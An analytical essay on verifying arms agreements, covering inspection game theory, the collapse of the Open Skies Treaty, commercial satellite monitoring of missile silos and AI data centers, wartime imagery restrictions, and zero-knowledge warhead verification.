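If the weapons cost 1.2 and the program is sure to succeed, a state under inspection always arms. A state closed to inspection does equally well whether or not it arms, so it may arm only some of the time. It has to arm sometimes, or the opportunists would have nothing to fear. In the model, doubt about whether a state is armed partly replaces weapons as a deterrent, so inspections can cause the arms buildup they are meant to prevent.

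Normally, an armed state would show its weapons to deter opportunists, so a refusal would suggest that a state was unarmed. This inference, called unraveling, can fail in this model because an armed state may be afraid to show its weapons. The big power thinks there is a small chance that the state's leader is reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists. If the state reveals weapons unexpectedly, the big power may conclude that its leader is reckless and attack. Armed and unarmed states then both have reason to keep inspectors out, so refusal shows neither what a state has nor what it intends.

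In the model, a demand for inspections can also reveal something about the state making it. Only an opportunist would act on the findings, because hawks and doves would do the same thing whether or not the small power is armed. In one version, the big power can send either a tough message demanding inspections or a conciliatory one. Only opportunists send the tough message, and the small power responds by arming. This reverses the usual assumption that the party asking for verification is the one seeking agreement.

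That conclusion applies to a narrow set of cases. If weapons are so expensive that an open state would not build them anyway, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. In the model, the big power also cannot promise to leave an unarmed state alone, and an attack is a realistic option. In the INF talks, both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither had to fear that proof of compliance would invite an invasion.

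Doubt about whether a state is armed is a risky form of protection, even for weak states. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, some opportunists attack a state that refuses inspection and turns out to be armed, though they would not have attacked if they had known. In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) compared a world with inspections to one without and found that deterrence by doubt was the best outcome for both sides only under limited conditions. Otherwise, doubt led to arming and conflict.

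## Why did the Open Skies Treaty collapse?

The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed it in 1992. It was meant to calm fears by letting every member observe the others, and it did not limit weapons. The negotiators tried to give all members equal access, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, each complaining about what the other could do with the pictures.

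### Eisenhower's offer of 1955

President Dwight Eisenhower first proposed the idea to the Soviet Union at a summit in Geneva in July 1955. In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) called for the two countries to exchange "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other photograph everything from the air. He presented this as protection against surprise attack and a first step toward disarmament under inspection.

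The American record of that evening, Bohlen (1955), *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, describes Nikita Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev objected that the flights would leave both arsenals as they were and merely let intelligence services confirm their fragmentary information. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Zhukov that he would have paid many rubles during the war for good photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev answered that this was true in wartime. The exchange somewhat helped the Soviet case, because a government reassured by photographs in peacetime could later use them to guide its bombers.

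The Soviet Union also believed the United States had more to gain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The Soviet Union was the more secretive and the weaker of the two countries. In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, Sergei Khrushchev recalled that his father's secret was that he had nothing to hide, and that his father feared a nuclear strike if the West learned how weak the Soviet Union was. This is a son's recollection, but it matches Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a weak state keeps its rival guessing by refusing inspections.

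Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would refuse his plan and had thought their refusal would make them look like the main obstacle to arms control, according to HISTORY.com's *President Eisenhower presents his “Open Skies” plan* (2009). If so, the United States stood to gain photographs if the Soviets accepted and a propaganda victory if they refused. After they refused, it took photographs without permission, sending U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union from July 4, 1956, until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960.

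### Rules for equal access

President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989. Both superpowers had spy satellites by then, so the flights would reveal much less new information, and the Soviet Union had less reason to fear them. The treaty came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

Under the treaty's text, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), the observing state had to give at least 72 hours' notice before arriving in the host country, but submitted its route only after it arrived. The host could propose changes for reasons such as bad weather, but could not put any place off limits, including military bases. The flight could start 24 hours after the observers submitted the route, and had to finish within 96 hours of their arrival. The host therefore had time to pause a sensitive exercise, but not to move an army.

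Other rules tried to equalize what members could learn:

| Rule | What it was meant to equalize |
|---|---|
| A member may make no more flights a year than it must accept: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany, 2 for Portugal | Watching and being watched |
| A member may use no more than half its flights over any one country | The burden on a single rival |
| Every sensor must be commercially available to all members, and cameras may show detail no finer than 30 centimeters | The view from rich and poor countries' aircraft |
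| The host may inspect the aircraft, put its own people aboard, or insist on supplying the aircraft itself | Each side's knowledge of what the observers collect |
| The host gets a copy of the images, and any other member can buy one | Information between members with and without aircraft |

At the treaty's resolution limit of 30 centimeters, an analyst can tell a battle tank from an artillery piece and one type of missile from another. The treaty also banned equipment for recording electronic signals, apart from what the aircraft and its agreed sensors needed. The cameras stayed covered on the way to and from the observation route, and the covers could be removed only from outside the aircraft. During the flight, the host country could station a flight monitor at every sensor console. Afterward, both sides watched the film being sealed in containers.

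A host country therefore had far more control over an Open Skies aircraft than Iraq had over the UN inspectors' radio relays, where American technicians reportedly hid antennas. An Open Skies crew would have had to hide such equipment from the host's specialists, who searched the aircraft and then flew in it.

But the rules could equalize only what each member was allowed to collect, and what it learned also depended on what it already knew. When the United States signed, most analysts expected it to learn little from the flights that it had not already learned from its satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters argued that the United States would still benefit because most members had no satellites and would be less likely to stumble into a crisis if they could see for themselves.

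### Kaliningrad, Georgia and a missed exercise

The best-known dispute began in 2014, when a Polish flight spent several hours crossing back and forth over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian exclave of about 15,000 square kilometers between Poland and Lithuania. Richter (2020), in *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty*, explains that Poland was within its rights because flights from the airfield it used were allowed to cover up to 5,000 kilometers. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia complained the flight had disrupted the region's only international airport and "entailed serious financial costs". Russia then limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometers.

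Russia violated the treaty by changing the rule alone, but the limit did not hide much. The treaty lets cameras cover the ground up to 50 kilometers on each side of the aircraft, so a 500-kilometer flight could in principle photograph 50,000 square kilometers, more than three times the area of the exclave. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative American think tank, acknowledged that the limit did not put any particular point off limits. It mainly prevented long flights with repeated passes. The treaty sets a limit of 600 kilometers for the Czech Republic, which is about five times as large as the exclave.

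A second dispute concerned Russia's borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia and that Russia recognized as independent states in 2008. The treaty keeps flights 10 kilometers from the border of any country that is not a member, and from 2010 Russia applied this rule along its borders with the two regions. Western governments consider both regions part of Georgia, which is a member, so accepting the restriction would have meant treating them as countries. Richter notes that cameras could capture most of what mattered in the 10-kilometer strip from outside it, so the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, made this a complaint about sovereignty, accusing Russia of using the restriction to "advance false claims that these occupied territories are independent states", according to 1TV's *U.S. to Withdraw from ‘Open Skies,’ Citing Russian Encroachment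 on Neighbors’ Sovereignty*.

The dispute over Georgia did more practical damage than the one over Kaliningrad. Georgia barred Russian flights in 2012. In late 2017 Russia refused to accept the ban any longer, and the members could not agree on how to divide up the 2018 flights, so they made no ordinary observation flights that year. Flights resumed in 2019 after Russia made concessions.

In September 2019, Russia rejected part of the route for a joint American and Canadian flight because it crossed an area of central Siberia where a large military exercise, Tsentr, was under way. The refusal lasted only as long as the exercise, but it was arguably the most serious violation. The treaty existed to let members see what their neighbors' armed forces were doing, and Russia had closed the one area where its forces were doing something unusual.

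US officials had smaller complaints too. They said in 2015 that they had been unable to fly near the border between Russia and Ukraine since an airliner was shot down there in 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties Closing Skies* (2015). They also objected to restrictions over Moscow and to a minimum altitude over Chechnya, which Russia lifted in 2016. Turkey also refused a flight, turning down a Russian one near its Syrian border in early 2016.

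The United States retaliated in 2017 by restricting Russian flights over Alaska and the Pacific so tightly that Russian aircraft could no longer reach Hawaii. The response was proportionate, and the treaty's reciprocity made it possible. But Russia kept its limit on flights over Kaliningrad, and both countries were now restricting flights.

### Better cameras and the charge of espionage

The original treaty specified black-and-white film. When Russia switched to digital cameras, the United States held up their certification for a long time in 2013 and again in September 2018. Some American military and intelligence officials warned that the new optics could make up for weaknesses in Russia's satellites. Critics replied that the same 30-centimeter resolution limit applied to digital cameras as to film, and that commercial satellites could already do at least as well.

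In November 2019, a senior Trump administration official accused Russia of using the treaty to spy, citing a 2017 flight over Washington that photographed important military and political sites. In May 2020, Pompeo alleged that Russia was using treaty images to help it target infrastructure, according to the Arms Control Association.

Richter dismisses the spying charge because American specialists had certified the cameras, approved the route and sat in the aircraft. That is a good answer to any suggestion of secret collection, but not to the charge about targeting. The treaty allowed flights to photograph factories, airports, roads and railways, so Russia could have taken the pictures legally and then given them to its military planners. Members had promised to use the images only for the treaty's purposes, but nobody could check whether they did.

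It is unclear how much such images would have added, since power stations and bridges do not move and Russia could have found them on maps, in its own satellite pictures or in commercial ones. *The Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2000) reported that virtually all observers expected foreign flights to pose no security threat to the United States. Precision weapons have since made exact locations more useful, but the public case that Russia needed the flights to find those locations rests mainly on officials' assertions.

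### The withdrawals

Trump announced in October 2019 that he intended to leave the treaty, and his administration gave the required six months' notice on May 22, 2020. Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. In its annual compliance report a month later, the State Department still offered to work "in good faith with Russia" on solutions, according to TASS's *US says ready to work with Russia to seek solutions* (2020). But the United States had already canceled its flights over Russia on the day it gave notice. Its withdrawal took effect on November 22. Pompeo said America was "more secure because of it", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020).

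The European allies shared many of the American complaints but wanted to keep the treaty. On the day of the notice, Germany, France and nine other European states issued a statement supporting it. All the parties in the German parliament backed a letter asking Congress to keep the United States in. The allies argued that they needed their own pictures. Most had no spy satellites, and an American government could choose which of its satellite images to show them. Pictures from an Open Skies flight were also harder to dispute, because Russian officers had been on board when the crew took them. Between March and July 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Western states flew 22 missions over western Russia and Ukraine.

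Russia denied violating the treaty and complained that other members obstructed its own flights. At an October 2020 conference, its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, pointed out that Russia had allowed a flight that February to exceed the 500-kilometer limit over Kaliningrad, the Arms Control Association reports. This suggests the limit was negotiable, though Russia made the exception only after Washington had told its allies it wanted to leave the treaty.

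After the United States left, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia. If they passed their pictures to Washington, the United States would keep much of the treaty's benefit. Russia therefore asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share the data. It submitted a draft decision to the treaty's commission on December 11, 2020, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It did not get the assurances it wanted, and announced on January 15, 2021 that it would leave too.

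Russia's demand was hard to satisfy, and Pompeo's charge was hard to disprove, because the treaty controlled the cameras well but had no means of controlling copies of the images. Even if every ally had signed a guarantee, Russia could not have seen what NATO governments, which routinely share intelligence, passed to one another. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States was no longer taking part in flights or receiving other members' data by April 2021, but Russia would have had to trust the United States on that.

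As a candidate, Joe Biden had criticized the U.S. withdrawal, and Russia's exit was not yet final when he took office. On May 27, 2021, his administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin. It had already told allies that returning while Russia was still violating the treaty might "send the wrong message". Vladimir Putin signed the exit law on June 7 (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*), and Russia left that December.

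The treaty is still in force in 2026 among 32 countries, 28 of them in NATO. NATO allies had never used it to check on one another, and members can no longer use it to fly over the United States or Russia, the two countries that mattered most. Germany had bought a new observation aircraft in 2017 that was due to enter service in mid-2021, as Russia was leaving.

### Who learned more from the flights?

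Defenders of the treaty often point out that the United States flew over Russia about three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. In 2019, the totals were 18 and 7. By 2020, members had made some 1,500 flights, about 500 of them over Russia and Belarus, and the United States had taken part in about 200 of those. Russia made about 70 flights over the United States between 2002 and 2016.

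These figures show that Russia was more closely watched, but not that it learned less. A flight is worth more to a country with poor satellites. On the 2019 totals, Russia would have learned more overall if it gained more than 2.6 times as much information from an average flight as the United States did. Nobody has published an estimate of that ratio, but it could well have been higher, given how good American satellites are. Aircraft can fly under clouds and take routes that a satellite's orbit does not allow, but the host knows in advance that they are coming.

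Russia's choices suggest that it did not find flights over the United States especially valuable. It could have requested up to 21 a year, but it planned only seven for 2020 and used most of its allowance over Europe. The United States planned to use all 21 of its flights over Russia that year, even though its leaders considered them redundant. Some of those flights were probably meant to benefit allies, who could join the missions and use the pictures.

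The allies had the most to gain per flight because many of them had no other independent source of information. Whether the United States benefited overall therefore depends on how it valued their security. It could reasonably conclude that it was losing if it compared only its own new information with Russia's, but it could consider the same flights worthwhile if it also wanted its allies to be well informed and Russia to be less nervous about NATO. The broader view prevailed in Washington in 1992 and the narrower one in 2020, although satellites gave the United States an advantage in both years.

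This reverses the pattern in Iraq, where the stronger state could exploit what inspectors saw. Under Open Skies, the United States had better intelligence of its own, so it had less to learn from equal access, and it left first. In 1955, when neither side had satellites and the Soviet Union was almost closed to outsiders, a similar exchange would have favored the United States, and the Soviet Union refused it.

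### Why the United States left when it did

Russia's violations were real, and the Obama administration had raised most of the same issues in 2015. But it stayed in the treaty, and by 2020 Russia's record was mixed. Russia had lifted the restriction over Chechnya, made concessions over Georgia and relaxed the Kaliningrad limit at least once, but its refusal over the Tsentr exercise was new. In *Some Thoughts on Modern Arms Control Challenges*, Ford (2021), who had recently left a senior post at the State Department, argues in general terms that a pattern of minor violations can add up to a major problem. Ford is right that a treaty means little if members can ignore parts of it. Yet the United States never claimed a material breach of Open Skies, meaning one serious enough to justify suspending the treaty at once, although it had claimed one of the INF Treaty in 2019. Georgia was the only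 member to make that claim about Open Skies.

Unequal gains do not explain the timing any better. The United States already had better satellites than Russia when it signed, and digital cameras did not relax the treaty's limit on image resolution. But because of those satellites, the United States would lose little information by leaving, which made the treaty easy to give up once relations with Russia had deteriorated.

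Money was a minor factor. The two American observation aircraft dated from the early 1960s and needed replacing, but members could borrow one another's aircraft, as Germany had done since losing its own in a 1997 crash. The Air Force retired both American aircraft in May and June 2021, after the U.S. withdrawal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*.

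The biggest change was in American politics. Republican senators, including Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton, had campaigned against the treaty, and Trump was already leaving other agreements. His administration gave notice of withdrawal without first giving Congress the 120 days' warning that a recent law required. But Don Bacon, a Republican congressman whose Nebraska district included the aircraft's base, called the withdrawal a "mistake". In *No Losers*, Perkovich sees a broader pattern in which Russia tends to cheat on agreements and the United States tends to leave them, partly because American politicians suffer politically for compromising with rivals.

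Biden's decision not to return makes it hard to blame Trump alone. Biden's administration cited Russia's violations, though rejoining would probably also have required a two-thirds vote in a divided Senate. Most likely, the violations provided the grounds for withdrawal, American satellites meant the United States would lose little by leaving, and a president hostile to such agreements decided when to do it. Another president might well have kept retaliating in Alaska and negotiating over Kaliningrad.

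Unequal access contributed much more directly to Russia's exit. For 18 years, Russia had accepted American flights over its territory in exchange for its own flights over the United States. After the American withdrawal in November 2020, it would have had to keep its territory open to America's allies without being able to fly over the United States, and with no way to know who else saw the allies' images.

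## What changes when checking needs no consent?

Unlike Open Skies aircraft, satellites don't need permission, because they pass above the airspace a country controls. The country below cannot inspect the camera, propose another route or ask for a copy of the pictures.

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union objected to spying from orbit, but it dropped the objection once it had spy satellites of its own. In the ABM Treaty and SALT I, both signed in 1972, it and the United States promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, or to impede them through deliberate concealment. This early legal acceptance of monitoring without consent was narrow. It bound only two countries, and neither had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. The last treaty to apply the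 promise to long-range missiles expired in February 2026.

Secrecy also made the satellites more useful. According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, US verification relied partly on the Soviet Union not knowing when a satellite was overhead or what it could see. In 1979, US officials worried that Moscow had obtained those details, and congressional leaders questioned whether satellites could still verify the SALT II treaty. Today anybody can find out roughly what commercial satellites see. A cheat can use that information to build better decoys, but also learns from it that somebody will probably notice a large construction site.

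### What commercial pictures show

In April 1986, while Moscow was playing down the Chernobyl nuclear accident, news organizations broadcast images of it from an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one (Wilson 2021). This ended governments' monopoly on such pictures. By 2018, 38 countries had reconnaissance or other remote-sensing satellites. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, now has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026).

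What an analyst can learn depends largely on resolution, meaning the width of ground that one dot in the picture covers, and on how often a satellite returns to the same place. Recent high-resolution pictures cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Other kinds of image are free or work when ordinary cameras do not:

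| Type of image | Typical or best resolution | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical images from Europe's Sentinel-2 | 10 meters | Cleared land and new buildings | Too coarse to count equipment |
| Commercial optical images | 30 to 50 centimeters | Vehicles, generators and cooling units | Clouds, darkness and price |
| Commercial radar | 25 centimeters | Watching at night and through clouds | Harder to interpret |
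| Commercial thermal infrared | 3.5 meters | Heat from running equipment | Too coarse for small objects |

Pictures are most useful when analysts have a specific claim to compare them with. In Memphis, xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center, but aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists also checked an announcement by Khazna, an Emirati company, that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete. A picture taken 18 days before the announcement showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion four months later.

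Analysts also use power and shipping data. The Memphis utility published the capacity of two substations, which helped analysts estimate a third's from its size. Ships carrying stolen grain often hide or falsify the positions they broadcast, so Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, used Planet's daily satellite images to follow them.

### China's missile silos

In 2021, independent analysts discovered that China was building about 300 missile silos in its northern and western deserts. Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute found the first field, near Yumen in Gansu province. Analysts already knew of a training area where Chinese builders covered silos with inflatable domes during construction, so Eveleth searched Planet's satellite images of the region for similar domes. He found about 120 construction sites in a grid, roughly 3 kilometers apart. Within weeks,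 Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field of about 110 near Hami, in Xinjiang. A researcher at the US Air Force's Air University then found a third in Inner Mongolia.

The pattern of domes, trenches and roads made silos by far the most likely explanation, although some Chinese commentators suggested wind farms. But the pictures could not show how many silos would hold missiles, or how many warheads each missile would carry. China might have planned to move a few missiles among many silos to confuse an attacker, as the United States once considered doing. In December 2025, the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three silo fields.

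The US government probably learned little from the discovery. After the second field became public, US Strategic Command remarked that the public was finding out what the command had been saying all along. But other governments and private citizens could now examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on American officials' word.

### Measuring a data center from above

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data center's power can be estimated from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers use this to estimate computing capacity. They find sites through news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images, then look for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. They count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate how much heat the units can remove using specifications for hundreds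 of products. They then subtract an allowance for lighting and power supplies to get the power available to the computers.

The last step is to divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For many non-Nvidia chips, Epoch multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74. A 1,000-watt chip then needs 1,740 watts, so 100 megawatts can run about 57,000 of them. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying at the time.

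Permits provide a check on these estimates. At a Google data center in Omaha, the researchers estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers, almost exactly what a permit document indicated. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six separate estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. The method can also produce large errors. Epoch used the formula for the wrong kind of cooling on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size.

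Epoch AI expects an estimate of computing power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. This may be somewhat optimistic, because it adjusted its cooling model using some of the same reference values it compared the model with. An estimate based only on product specifications could be off by a factor of two.

Whether an estimate is precise enough depends on the question. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Chinese data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, with computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100 chips, or about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. With an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, Horinger's power could be anywhere from about 120 to 240 megawatts. The estimate is precise enough to show that the site is much smaller than Colossus 2, but not whether it would comply with a 200-megawatt limit.

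Coverage is also uncertain. On December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so 21 to 70 percent could be at sites it does not list. Many of these sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts, but a few large ones could be hard to recognize too. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

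Even a perfect estimate of a site's size would not show who is using the chips, because cloud companies rent capacity to AI developers, often under secret arrangements. Pictures taken during construction may reveal where the rows of computers will go, and infrared images may eventually show whether the equipment is running, but neither can distinguish a banned training run from permitted work.

Monitoring without consent also depends on how open the host country is. American local governments often publish permits online, and most of the data centers in Epoch's database are in the United States. If an AI agreement relied only on what outsiders could find, China could probably check American data centers more easily than the United States could check Chinese ones, unless American intelligence agencies could make up the difference.

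### Do reconnaissance satellites prevent wars?

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 to see whether having reconnaissance satellites was related to involvement in military disputes that caused many casualties. A serious dispute was significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they say satellite owners were still less likely to suffer a major attack after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Their summaries don't report the size of the effect.

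These adjustments make the result more credible but don't establish what caused it. Few countries had reconnaissance satellites during most of the period, and those that did were unusually powerful. Several also had nuclear weapons, which could deter an attack whether or not a country had satellites.

Early and Gartzke explain the effect by comparing satellites with human spies. A spy who finds a weakness has to keep the discovery secret, or the enemy will fix the weakness, and a secret advantage is most useful in a surprise attack. Everybody knows satellites are watching, but an army is still hard to hide from them. An attacker therefore cannot count on surprise, and a state that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to strike first.

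They also argue that an advantage both sides can see usually leads to concessions instead of war. If a strong state uses satellite information to threaten a weak one, and the weak one gives in without a fight, the case does not appear in the study as a high-casualty dispute. Reassurance better explains the especially strong effect when both states have satellites, because each can watch the other. The finding for pairs with only one satellite owner fits either coercion or reassurance. Overall, the study is better evidence that satellites reduce major fighting than that they reduce coercion.

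During Russia's military buildup around Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, Early and Gartzke wrote for Good Authority, a political science website, that satellites had made it impossible for Russia to take Ukraine by surprise, and that the size and cost of an open invasion might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. They added that exposure does not always prevent aggression and that satellites could not reveal his motives. Russia invaded anyway, which suggests that satellites may not deter a government willing to fight without surprise. Still, one war does not refute a statistical tendency, and the warnings gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions.

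More frequent pictures may also have different effects from the pictures available before 2010. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, lists constant surveillance of mobile missiles among the technologies that could help a country strike first. Mobile missiles protect their owner because an enemy does not know where they are. A picture every few days can confirm that the missiles exist, while continuous tracking could let the enemy destroy them.

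### When the pictures stop

A country that relies on someone else's satellites can lose access to the pictures. In March 2025, President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, and the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that the US government had bought. Ukraine had itself announced an agreement with satellite companies in May 2024 to restrict images of its territory, because it feared Russia would use them.

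The restrictions during the 2026 Iran war were much broader. On March 6, six days after the war began, Planet began delaying new pictures of the Gulf region by four days, and it soon extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran. Vantor, the other major American satellite company, also delayed or blocked images, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). On April 4, Planet made its hold indefinite. It said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so voluntarily, though Vantor told CJR that it had received no explicit request.

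Planet reopened access in July to about 250,000 pictures taken since March 9, according to Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026). But in November, the administration was again pressing companies to withhold detailed pictures of conflict zones, according to New York Times reporting recounted in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). By December, companies were restricting images of the Middle East again, and the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

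In 2026, the US government only had to ask satellite companies to withhold images, probably in part because it is the industry's main customer. Its licenses for these companies also let it block images on national security grounds, a power known as shutter control, but CJR reported in May that the government had never formally used it. In October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution.

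### Checking and targeting

The restrictions were officially justified by the risk that Iran would use the images to attack American and allied forces. The concern was reasonable, because a current image of an air base shows where the aircraft are parked. But as of May, there was no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies. Iran had its own satellite images, and news organizations reported that it was also getting targeting data from Russia and images from China.

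Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem. He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment. Before Planet's first delay, news organizations had used satellite pictures to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed this.

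Lair is mostly right about forces that move, since aircraft and ships will usually be elsewhere after two weeks. A delay protects bridges, radars and buildings less, and an attacker could still use a late picture to judge whether to hit a target again. But most arms control checks still work with some delay. Silos and data centers take months or years to build, so a two-week-old picture would be nearly as useful as a current one. For disputed air strikes, however, investigators most need pictures from the first few days.

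Outsiders still learned about damage to American bases during the blackout. In May, The Washington Post documented 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. As Kelevitch (2026) recounts in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, the reporters started with 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Iran had an interest in showing successful attacks, so the reporters needed the European pictures even though they were much less detailed. The reporters also found ten damaged structures in older Planet images that Iran's pictures did not show.

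The restrictions therefore did more to limit independent scrutiny than to keep images from Iran. Wider access to images narrows the great powers' information advantage in peacetime, but cutting off that access can restore much of it during a war, when smaller countries and journalists most need independent evidence. Countries with their own satellites, or with allies willing to share images, can keep watching.

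Some governments are responding by building satellites. Pakistan launched five in the 16 months to April 2026. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that Washington cannot switch off, but it built them with the Finnish company Iceye. Kelevitch points out that Finland is subject to European export controls, and that by July the European Union had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after an American request. Kelevitch concludes that the Gulf states have mostly exchanged dependence on the United States for dependence on other suppliers.

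An agreement that relied on commercial satellite images would be safer if its suppliers were in several rival countries, because no single government could stop them all from selling. Its members could also promise not to restrict sales of the images needed for checking. The 1972 pledge did not cover sales, because each superpower had its own satellites.

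## Can a party prove compliance and reveal nothing else?

Countries can count missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads inside them or in storage. US-Russian treaties have relied on counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and easy to identify. If a future treaty limited warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that an object in a closed container was a real warhead without learning how its owner built it. This is difficult because the measurements that identify a warhead most reliably also reveal the most about its design.

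### Who builds the measuring device?

The traditional answer is an information barrier, which keeps a warhead's radiation readings inside the device that takes them. A computer in the device analyzes the readings, and a green or red light shows whether the object passed.

The host and the inspector both have to trust the device. The host fears that it will leak the readings, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) points out that the device would most likely stay with the host between inspections, so the inspector would have to test it again every time. The electronics that hide the readings also give both sides more to check.

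The two sides could build the device together. The American Physical Society article *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports the argument that a fairly simple device is easier to check on arrival if both sides already know its design. The inspector would still have to confirm that the delivered device matched that design.

They would also have to agree on what the device tests. It could check for a few agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the IAEA took this approach in a joint project from 1996 to 2002. But the host can see from an agreed list exactly what the test will ignore. Alternatively, the device could compare each object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This is a stricter test, but the device has to handle a detailed fingerprint of a real weapon.

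### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A zero-knowledge proof lets a party convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s for digital information, according to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015).

Glaser and colleagues use marbles to explain how a party could prove compliance and reveal nothing else. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags held the same number. Bob can't work out how many marbles Alice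 added because he never saw how many were there before. If the bags differed, Alice could try to hide it by preparing one false pair, but this would work only if Bob left that pair until last, which would happen one time in ten.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied this to warheads. The inspection sends a beam of neutrons at a warhead, and they pass through some parts more easily than others. An array of detectors behind the warhead contains tiny droplets, some of which turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubble counts across the array would normally form an image of the warhead's interior.

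To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the complement of the image, like a photographic negative. Suppose the beam would produce 1,000 bubbles at each point if nothing were in the way. At a dense part of the reference warhead, enough neutrons get through to produce 400, so the host preloads that detector with 600. At a thinner part, where 700 would appear, the host preloads 300. An identical warhead then brings every detector to 1,000. The inspector could have predicted this before the test, so she learns nothing about the design. If somebody had removed material from the dense part and 550 bubbles appeared there, the total would be 1,150, an excess of 150, whereas chance alone typically moves a count of 1,000 by only about 32.

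The host might cheat by preloading an array with a negative that matches a fake warhead. To guard against this, the host supplies one preloaded array for each object, including the reference warhead, and the inspector randomly assigns the arrays to the objects. If the fake warhead's negative were paired with the real warhead, the count would be uneven. With one reference and one test object, Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

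More objects make cheating harder. Suppose there are ten, one of them the reference warhead, and the measurement misses 10 percent of mismatches. A host that presented nine fakes with nine matching negatives would escape detection if the one honest negative were paired with the reference warhead, which happens 10 percent of the time. Otherwise, it would escape only if the measurement missed the mismatch. Its chance of escaping one round is therefore 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 19 percent. The 81 percent chance of detection is well above the 60 percent needed to deter cheating in the earlier example based on Avenhaus's formula.

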